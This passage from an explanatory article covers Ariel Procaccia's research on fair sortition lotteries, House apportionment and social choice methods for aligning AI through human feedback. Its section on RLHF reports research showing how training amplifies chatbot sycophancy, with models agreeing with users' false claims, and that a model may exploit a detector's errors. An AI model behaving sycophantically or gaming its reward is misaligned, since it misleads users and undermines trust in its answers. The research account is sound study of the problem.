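The team released the algorithm as open-source software in 2020. By June 2021 the Sortition Foundation, where one of the paper's co-authors worked, had used it to select more than 40 panels. Its uses include Scotland's climate assembly and a citizens' jury on assisted dying in Jersey. Organizations in Germany, France and the United States have also adopted it. In 2021 Paul Gölz and Gili Rusak led the launch of Panelot, a free website where anyone can run it.

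The algorithm also lets organizers hold the draw in public. For a Michigan assembly on Covid-19 policy in 2020, the organizers turned the lottery into a numbered list of 1,000 panels, and lottery machines drew the three digits of the winning number. Volunteers could check their chances by counting the panels they were on.

### A reason to lie

The table also shows a weakness of LEXIMIN, which raises the lowest chances without limiting the highest. The old man's chance rises from 1/2 to 2/3. Baharav and Flanigan (2024) explain in *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* that volunteers can exploit this by claiming characteristics that are scarce in the pool, and can sometimes guarantee themselves a seat.

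Even in the small case, a volunteer can gain by lying. If the young man claims to be old, the only valid pairs consist of one of the two "old" men and a young woman. His chance of selection rises from 1/3 to 1/2, and the old woman's falls to zero. Organizers can check a volunteer's age, but hardly their stated views on climate change.

Baharav and Flanigan propose a rule called Goldilocks, which limits both extremes by minimizing the sum of two ratios: the highest chance divided by the average, and the average divided by the lowest. In the small case, this gives the old man a chance of about 57 percent and each young woman about 28 percent. In tests on nine real panels, the lowest chance was always at least 70 percent of the highest achievable minimum, and the highest chance was at most 1.38 times the lowest achievable maximum. Organizers have since used a version of the rule for real assemblies.

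### Who volunteers and what quotas miss

All of these algorithms choose from people who have already agreed to take part. *Putting the practice of sortition on firmer foundations* (2021), a post on the sortition blog Equality by Lot, criticizes the *Nature* paper on this point, noting that the volunteers are usually very unrepresentative and that quotas only "supposedly" compensate. The objection is strong because even if a quota guarantees enough members with little education, the ones who give up several weekends may have more free time or more trust in government than their neighbors who ignored the letter.

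Procaccia and his colleagues offered a partial answer in *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (2020). They estimate how likely different kinds of people are to volunteer, and favor volunteers from reluctant groups so that every resident has a nearly equal chance of ending up on the panel. This corrects only for differences that the estimates capture, and it cannot help if some kinds of people never volunteer. In 2025 Procaccia and three colleagues published a method for choosing alternates to replace members who drop out, but alternates have to be willing to serve too. Bouricius's compulsory jury would deal with the problem directly, but it would force people to take part.

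Quotas also cover only the traits that organizers measure. Climate Assembly UK's seven criteria, for example, did not include income. Separate quotas for age and region also do not guarantee a suitable number of young Londoners. De Azevedo and Gölz found in *Maximally Random Sortition* (2026) that LEXIMIN can make both problems worse because it draws from a small number of panels.

Many different lotteries can give people the same individual chances. Suppose four volunteers are competing for two seats and there are no quotas. Everyone has a 50 percent chance if the organizers draw one of the six possible pairs at random. Everyone also has a 50 percent chance if the organizers split the volunteers into two pairs and flip a coin, but then volunteers from different pairs can never serve together. De Azevedo and Gölz's main algorithm, MaxEntropy, gives every valid panel the same probability,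 as the first lottery does. A second version keeps LEXIMIN's individual chances and otherwise makes the lottery as random as possible.

They tested the algorithms on data from 86 real panels. When the second version aimed to match LEXIMIN's selection chances, its panels contained about 10 percent more distinct combinations of characteristics than LEXIMIN's. The researchers also removed one set of quotas at a time, such as those for age, and checked whether the panels still met them. Their algorithms did better on this test too, mainly because LEXIMIN often had no chance of meeting the removed quotas. In 2021, Flanigan and colleagues found that the greedy algorithm and LEXIMIN represented groups defined by combinations of characteristics about equally well, but they examined only one panel.

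The extra diversity can reduce fairness. The volunteer least likely to be selected had an average chance of 3.4 percent under MaxEntropy, compared with 8 percent under LEXIMIN. The second version is meant to avoid this loss, but it is slow and could handle only about half of the panels. Gölz, who helped design LEXIMIN, and De Azevedo are now adding MaxEntropy to Panelot as an alternative for organizers.

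*Boosting Sortition via Proportional Representation* (2024) presents another approach, an algorithm that groups similar people into clusters and draws representatives from within them, so that every sizable group is represented on every panel and everyone has the same chance of being selected. Equal chances are the right goal when organizers can draw from the whole population, but with Climate Assembly UK's volunteers, equal chances would have given the most educated group about 63 percent of the seats.

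### What happens to the recommendations

Even a perfectly fair draw does not give an assembly influence or give the rest of the public a reason to accept its conclusions. In a footnote to his 2019 column, Procaccia quotes critics of two later Irish assemblies, who warned that the assemblies would "absolve politicians from making the decisions they are elected to take". He calls the warning ironic but doesn't answer it.

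His own examples are the best reply to the critics. He writes in the column that Ireland's assemblies "decided to legalize" gay marriage and abortion, but they only made recommendations, and the country decided in referendums. In 2019, the German-speaking part of Belgium established a permanent council of 24 randomly selected members, who organize citizens' assemblies. Parliament has to discuss the assemblies' recommendations but doesn't have to adopt them. In both countries, assemblies add to elected government without replacing it, so the critics' worry applies more to Bouricius's design, where juries would make the laws.

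Procaccia also argues that an assembly gains legitimacy by resembling the population, because citizens seem to find decisions more acceptable when people like themselves have made them. He cites no study for this in his article. He mentions hundreds of assemblies but describes a resulting policy change only in Ireland and in Jersey, whose parliament agreed in principle to allow assisted dying. These cases show that governments sometimes act on assemblies' recommendations, but not how often. A public draw like Michigan's can assure people that nobody rigged the selection, though someone who objects to the recommendations may still question whether 110 strangers have the right to make them.

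### A lottery for fractions of seats

In his May 2021 BloombergQuint column, *Let's Raffle Off Congressional Seats*, Procaccia proposes using a lottery to settle how many seats each state gets in the House of Representatives. Voters would still elect the members. Based on the 2020 census, New York deserved 26.56 of the 435 seats. The current formula gave it 26, and it missed a 27th by just 89 residents. Procaccia's lottery would give New York a 56 percent chance of the extra seat, and Colorado, which deserved 7.60 seats, a 60 percent chance of an eighth.

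A state entitled to 2.4 seats would always get two and have a 40 percent chance of a third. On average it would get 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 = 2.4 seats. A counting error of 89 people would barely change its chances.

The states can't hold separate draws, because the seats might not add up to 435. The mathematician Geoffrey Grimmett solved this in 2004. His method puts the states in random order and lays their shares end to end along a number line, starting at a random point between 0 and 1. A state gets a seat for every whole number that falls within its stretch. A stretch of length 2.4 contains three whole numbers 40 percent of the time and two otherwise. The stretches have a combined length of 435, so the seats always add up to 435.

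Many other lotteries have the same two properties, so Gölz, Peters and Procaccia (2022) looked for further guarantees in the companion paper, *In This Apportionment Lottery, the House Always Wins*. They wanted to avoid a paradox from the 1880 census, after which officials found that increasing the House from 299 to 300 seats would have taken a seat from Alabama. The researchers constructed a lottery in which no state loses a seat when the House grows. They also proved that another paradox is unavoidable if every state's share must be rounded to a neighboring whole number. In some cases, one state will lose a seat while another gains one, even though the first state's population has not fallen and the second's has not grown.

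Aziz, Mackenzie and Suzuki (2026), in *Sampford Apportionment Satisfies Threshold Monotonicity*, added a guarantee for coalitions, using a different lottery based on an established sampling method. They write about political parties, but the mathematics is the same for states. If every member of a coalition becomes entitled to more seats and everyone else to fewer, the coalition's chance of reaching any given number of seats never falls. Without this guarantee, a lottery can be fair to each party separately and still make a growing coalition less likely to win a majority. They also proved that, with seven or more parties, no lottery of this kind can satisfy a stronger condition, which compares a growing coalition with a shrinking one and lets all other parties' entitlements change freely.

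Procaccia admits in the column that many people would find a lottery hard to understand and trust, and that his own method would be more mysterious than Grimmett's. He is less convincing when he claims that a lottery would make complaints of inequity moot. A fixed formula could give a state entitled to 2.4 seats only two after every census, but the lottery is exactly fair only on average, and the country would hold it once a decade. The same state would have about a one-in-five chance of losing three draws in a row, which would leave it with two seats for 30 years.

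## Combining people's preferences to guide AI

People disagree about what an AI system should do, so its developers have to decide whose judgments it will follow. Procaccia treats this as a problem of social choice. In a 2014 interview, *Ariel Procaccia on economics and computation*, Luke Muehlhauser of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute asked him what he expected from voting theory over the next 15 years. Procaccia was optimistic about crowdsourcing, where a website pools the judgments of many people, because the designer is free to choose the voting rule and some questions have a right answer. Both reasons also apply to RoboVote's objective polls. He questioned the assumption that there is a right answer in politics, where opinions are subjective.

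Companies that train AI on people's judgments have the freedom he described, because they can combine those judgments however they like. But many of those judgments are as subjective as political ones.

### Virtual democracy

Procaccia's early proposal for ethical AI was virtual democracy, in which models of people vote in their place. Procaccia (2019) explained its three steps in a conference talk, *Putting Ethical AI to the Vote*.

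1. Voters give their preferences on a set of example dilemmas.
2. A learning algorithm uses these answers to build models of the voters' preferences, which can predict how they would judge a dilemma they have never seen.
3. When a new dilemma arises, the models predict everyone's vote, and a voting rule combines the predictions into a decision.

The talk covered two applications. One is a proof of concept for self-driving cars, trained on responses to Moral Machine, a website that asks visitors whom a driverless car should spare in an unavoidable crash. There would be no time to hold a vote before a crash, but the car could use existing models of people's preferences. The other is a tool to help 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh nonprofit, decide which organizations should receive donated food. If a grocery store offers 200 loaves of bread, one person's model might rank the nearest food pantry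 first and another's the poorest neighborhood, and the voting rule determines which gets the bread.

The outcome depends on how well the models predict voters' preferences. Suppose 60 of 100 voters prefer one option, and each model is wrong one time in five, independently of the others. The virtual vote will be 56 to 44 on average, and the majority's option will win about nine times in ten. But models can share errors. If the example dilemmas never mention whether an organization has a refrigerator, no model will account for refrigeration, and adding voters won't correct the omission.

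In *Recent press*, a notice on his website, Procaccia (2017) linked to stories about the car system in *The Outline*, Axios and Bloomberg and mentioned an "especially lively discussion on Reddit".

One objection to this method is that what voters prefer may not be right. If most would sacrifice an old pedestrian to save a young one, the car will probably do the same. Its makers could forbid it to consider age, but they would then be making that ethical decision themselves, before anyone voted. The method is easier to defend for food donations. The nonprofit can ask the people who give, deliver and receive the food, and its staff can reject a bad recommendation, which nobody has time to do in the second before a crash.

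### How RLHF counts votes

Chatbots raise the same question on a larger scale. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, annotators see two replies to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers use these choices to train a reward model that scores replies. They then train the chatbot to produce high-scoring replies without letting its behavior change too much.

The usual reward model follows the Bradley–Terry formula. If one reply's score is *d* points higher than another's, the chance that an annotator prefers it is 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᵈ). Equal scores give a 50 percent chance, and a lead of 1.1 points gives 75 percent.

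*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey Procaccia co-wrote, points out that this method treats disagreement as noise around one shared truth, an assumption he had questioned for politics in 2014. When annotators really want different things, fitting the scores amounts to holding an election. With unlimited data and a separate score for each reply, the election follows the Borda rule, which ranks replies by how often annotators would prefer them to a randomly drawn alternative. This is because the best-fitting scores reproduce each reply's average win rate, so replies with higher scores always have higher win rates.

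Borda favors replies that most people find acceptable over ones that some people love and others hate. That may suit a chatbot, though critics complain that it rewards blandness. Using Borda is a choice about values, and developers can make it without noticing.

Borda also has a weakness that matters for chatbots, which often produce several versions of the same answer. Suppose ten annotators compare three birthday toasts. Five rank them funny, warm, formal, three rank them warm, formal, funny, and two rank them formal, funny, warm. The funny toast wins under Borda. Now suppose the chatbot generates a second formal toast almost identical to the first, and the annotators split evenly on which of the two is better.

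| Toast | Win rate with three toasts | Win rate with four toasts |
|---|---|---|
| Funny | 60% | 57% |
| Warm | 55% | 63% |
| Formal | 35% | 40% |
| Near-copy of formal | – | 40% |

The warm toast now comes first, even though nobody has changed their mind, because it does well against formal toasts and there are now two of them. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025), Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang proposed giving less weight to replies that closely resemble others, so that two near-copies together count about as much as one reply. They proved that adding a near-copy then barely changes the scores, provided that small differences between replies have only a small effect on people's preferences. But somebody has to choose how to measure similarity, and comparing spelling can mislead because adding the word "not" changes only a few letters but can reverse a reply's meaning.

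### Overruling a unanimous preference

In practice, a reward model calculates a reply's score from the reply's features, since it can't learn a separate score for every reply. Using features also lets it score replies that no annotator has seen. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024), Procaccia and six colleagues showed that scoring replies this way can violate unanimity, one of the most basic axioms in social choice. Unanimity requires that if everyone prefers one reply to another, the preferred reply gets the higher score.

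Suppose a simple reward model scores an answer using only its length and the number of sources it cites, multiplying each by a fixed weight and adding the results. Four annotators compare four answers. They all like sources, but care more about length. Three prefer long answers and rank them D, C, B, A. The fourth prefers short ones and ranks them B, A, C, D. The last column shows the scores that best fit their choices under the Bradley–Terry formula, with A's score set to zero.

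| Answer | Words | Sources | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 100 | 1 | −0.08 |
| C | 200 | 0 | 0.43 |
| D | 600 | 10 | 1.31 |

All four annotators prefer B to A, yet A gets the higher score. The same three annotators prefer both C and D to A, so under the formula C and D should each score about 1.1 points more than A. But D is 500 words longer than A, while C is only 100 words longer, so a weight on length that gives C a reasonable lead gives D far too large a lead. The best fit reduces D's lead by putting a negative weight on sources, which also lowers B's score because B has one source.

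The problem comes from combining the annotators' preferences, because the same kind of model could reproduce any one annotator's ranking perfectly. The 2024 theorem covers a broad family of training formulas, and other researchers have extended it to more complex reward models. It proves that such failures exist but doesn't establish how often they happen in real systems. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that annotators are rarely unanimous, but argue that the axiom is still worth studying because every standard voting rule satisfies it.

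### When annotators reward agreement

A better voting rule can't help if the votes are biased. After RLHF, chatbots often become more sycophantic, agreeing more with users who are wrong. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) explain how this can happen in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. Annotators may prefer a supportive reply, or they may share the user's mistake. The reward model learns this preference for agreement, and training the chatbot to earn high scores amplifies it.

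In their idealized version of RLHF, training multiplies the probability of each reply by *e* to the power of *βr*, where *r* is the reply's score and *β* is the strength of training, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose a chatbot agrees with a false claim 20 percent of the time, and every agreeing reply scores one point higher than every correction. Training raises the rate of agreement to 40 percent if *β* is 1, and to 65 percent if *β* is 2. If the corrections scored one point higher instead, training with a *β* of 1 would cut agreement to 8 percent.

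Real scores vary among agreeing replies and among corrections. Weak training increases agreement if agreeing replies score higher on average. Strong training can increase agreement even if corrections score higher on average, because a few agreeing replies may have extremely high scores.

To measure how common the problem is, the researchers took factual questions and added pressure from the user, such as a wrong guess or "Are you sure?" For each prompt, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 corrections. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the prompts.

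The researchers then had a chatbot write several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more replies made agreement more common on the prompts where agreement scored better, and less common on the others. This is good evidence for the mechanism. The 30 to 40 percent figure is less certain, because the researchers told a model which side to take in each reply, and chatbots may write differently without such instructions.

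Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the score of any reply that agrees with a false claim. They calculated the penalty that stops agreement from increasing while otherwise changing the trained chatbot as little as possible. In the example, a penalty of one point brings agreement back to 20 percent. They did not test the penalty, though other researchers had already reduced sycophancy with a similar one. The method requires software that recognizes when a reply endorses a user's mistake, and a chatbot may learn to exploit that software's errors.

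These results complicate the case for treating alignment as social choice. A voting rule that represented the annotators perfectly would also pass on their preference for being agreed with. Shapira and colleagues see this as support for methods that replace human feedback with explicit rules or supervision by other models. But as Halpern and colleagues note, someone still has to combine people's views about which rules to adopt and decide what to do when the rules conflict.

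### What comparisons leave out

Like the rankings on RoboVote, pairwise comparisons don't show how strongly people feel.

Halpern and colleagues describe how much this can reduce total satisfaction. They assume that annotators choose with some randomness and are more likely to pick the reply they prefer when the difference matters more to them. If each annotator makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee the highest total satisfaction. The unavoidable worst-case loss grows as annotators become more consistent, because someone who always picks their favorite doesn't reveal how much they care. Standard RLHF can do at least about twice as badly as the best possible method when annotators are very consistent.

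A newer method, Nash learning from human feedback, achieves the best possible guarantee on satisfaction. Instead of scoring replies, it looks for a chatbot whose replies would win at least half of their comparisons against those of any other chatbot. This also helps when majority preferences form a cycle. Suppose three equal groups of annotators rank three toasts as follows: funny, warm, formal; warm, formal, funny; and formal, funny, warm. Two-thirds of the annotators prefer funny to warm, two-thirds prefer warm to formal, and two-thirds prefer formal to funny. No ranking can respect all three majorities, so Nash learning would offer each toast a third of the time. Adding exact copies of a toast would not affect this lottery, but adding near-copies could, however similar they were. Nash learning therefore still lacks the protection against near-copies that Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang designed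 for reward models.

Asking annotators for more information would help. In some models, two comparisons from each person are enough to work out the whole mix of preferences in the population. But developers would still have to decide whether to prefer replies that satisfy people more equally, which more data cannot settle. For example, a reply that gives everyone two units of satisfaction has the same total as one that gives half the people three units and the other half one.

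### Generative social choice

In a July 2025 talk, Procaccia discussed decisions with too many options to list, such as choosing among all possible policies, bills or statements. His approach, generative social choice, combines voting theory with large language models. He used it to find a short list of statements that represents a group's opinions proportionally.

Suppose 100 people want a list of five statements, each representing about 20 of them. Sixty people hold one view and 40 hold another. The five most popular statements could all reflect the majority's view, while a proportional list would have three statements for the majority and two for the minority.

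A language model can write a statement that many people would endorse even though none of them wrote it. It can also predict whether someone would endorse a statement they have never seen, much as the models in virtual democracy predict votes.

Procaccia presented an algorithm that provably has the properties he wants, a version that uses GPT, and lessons from a pilot of the whole process. He argued that such guarantees could ease people's concerns about using AI in democracy. They can assure participants that the algorithm will choose fairly if the language model works well. But no theorem about the algorithm can show that GPT represents people's opinions accurately. If GPT never generates the statement that would unite the minority, or wrongly predicts who would endorse it, the list can be unrepresentative even though the algorithm worked as designed. Participants can at least check the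 result by reading the five statements and saying whether any expresses their view.

According to his publications page, Procaccia also co-wrote a 2025 paper on using AI to find common ground between Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders.

### The AI profession

Three of Procaccia's op-eds are about AI as a profession and an industry. The first, "Tech Giants, Gorging on AI Professors Is Bad for You", appeared in January 2019. In a notice on his website titled *Bloomberg Opinion*, Procaccia (2019) described its subject as a "tragedy of the commons" in AI research, a situation in which everyone gains by taking more of a shared resource until too little is left for anyone. A company that hires a professor gets an expert, but if all companies do this, universities will have fewer people to train the experts that companies want to hire next.

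Procaccia has a visiting position at Meta Superintelligence Labs and still holds his chair at Harvard. The position is relevant to his writing about how companies should decide whose preferences their AI models follow, because Meta builds AI models and has to make that decision.

In July 2019, Procaccia (2019) discussed misleading claims about AI in *Beware of Geeks Bearing AI Gifts*. McDonald's had just paid $300 million for Dynamic Yield, a startup with a reputation for AI, and the startup's former head of content had written that its platform had nothing to do with AI. Procaccia distinguished deliberate hype from claims that mislead because the term "AI" is vague. As an example of hype, he cited the Long Island Iced Tea Corp., whose stock rose 289 percent in 2017 after it renamed itself Long Blockchain.

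He argued that the vagueness is as old as the field, which began with a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. A*, one of AI's most important algorithms, came out of work on a robot that could navigate around obstacles, and it chooses each step by adding two numbers. He therefore wanted investors and journalists to ask startups how their technology fits into the broader field. This might expose a company with no relevant technology, but if adding two numbers can count as AI, many ordinary software companies could give a good answer.

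The third op-ed, "It's Time for AI to Outgrow Gaming", appeared in the *Washington Post* in March 2020. In *Op-ed about AI and games in the Washington Post*, another notice on his website, Procaccia (2020) summarized its argument that researchers should apply AI's success in recreational games to strategic interactions in the real world. Chess and poker have fixed rules and an agreed way to tell who has won, but in many real conflicts people first have to agree on what would count as a good outcome.
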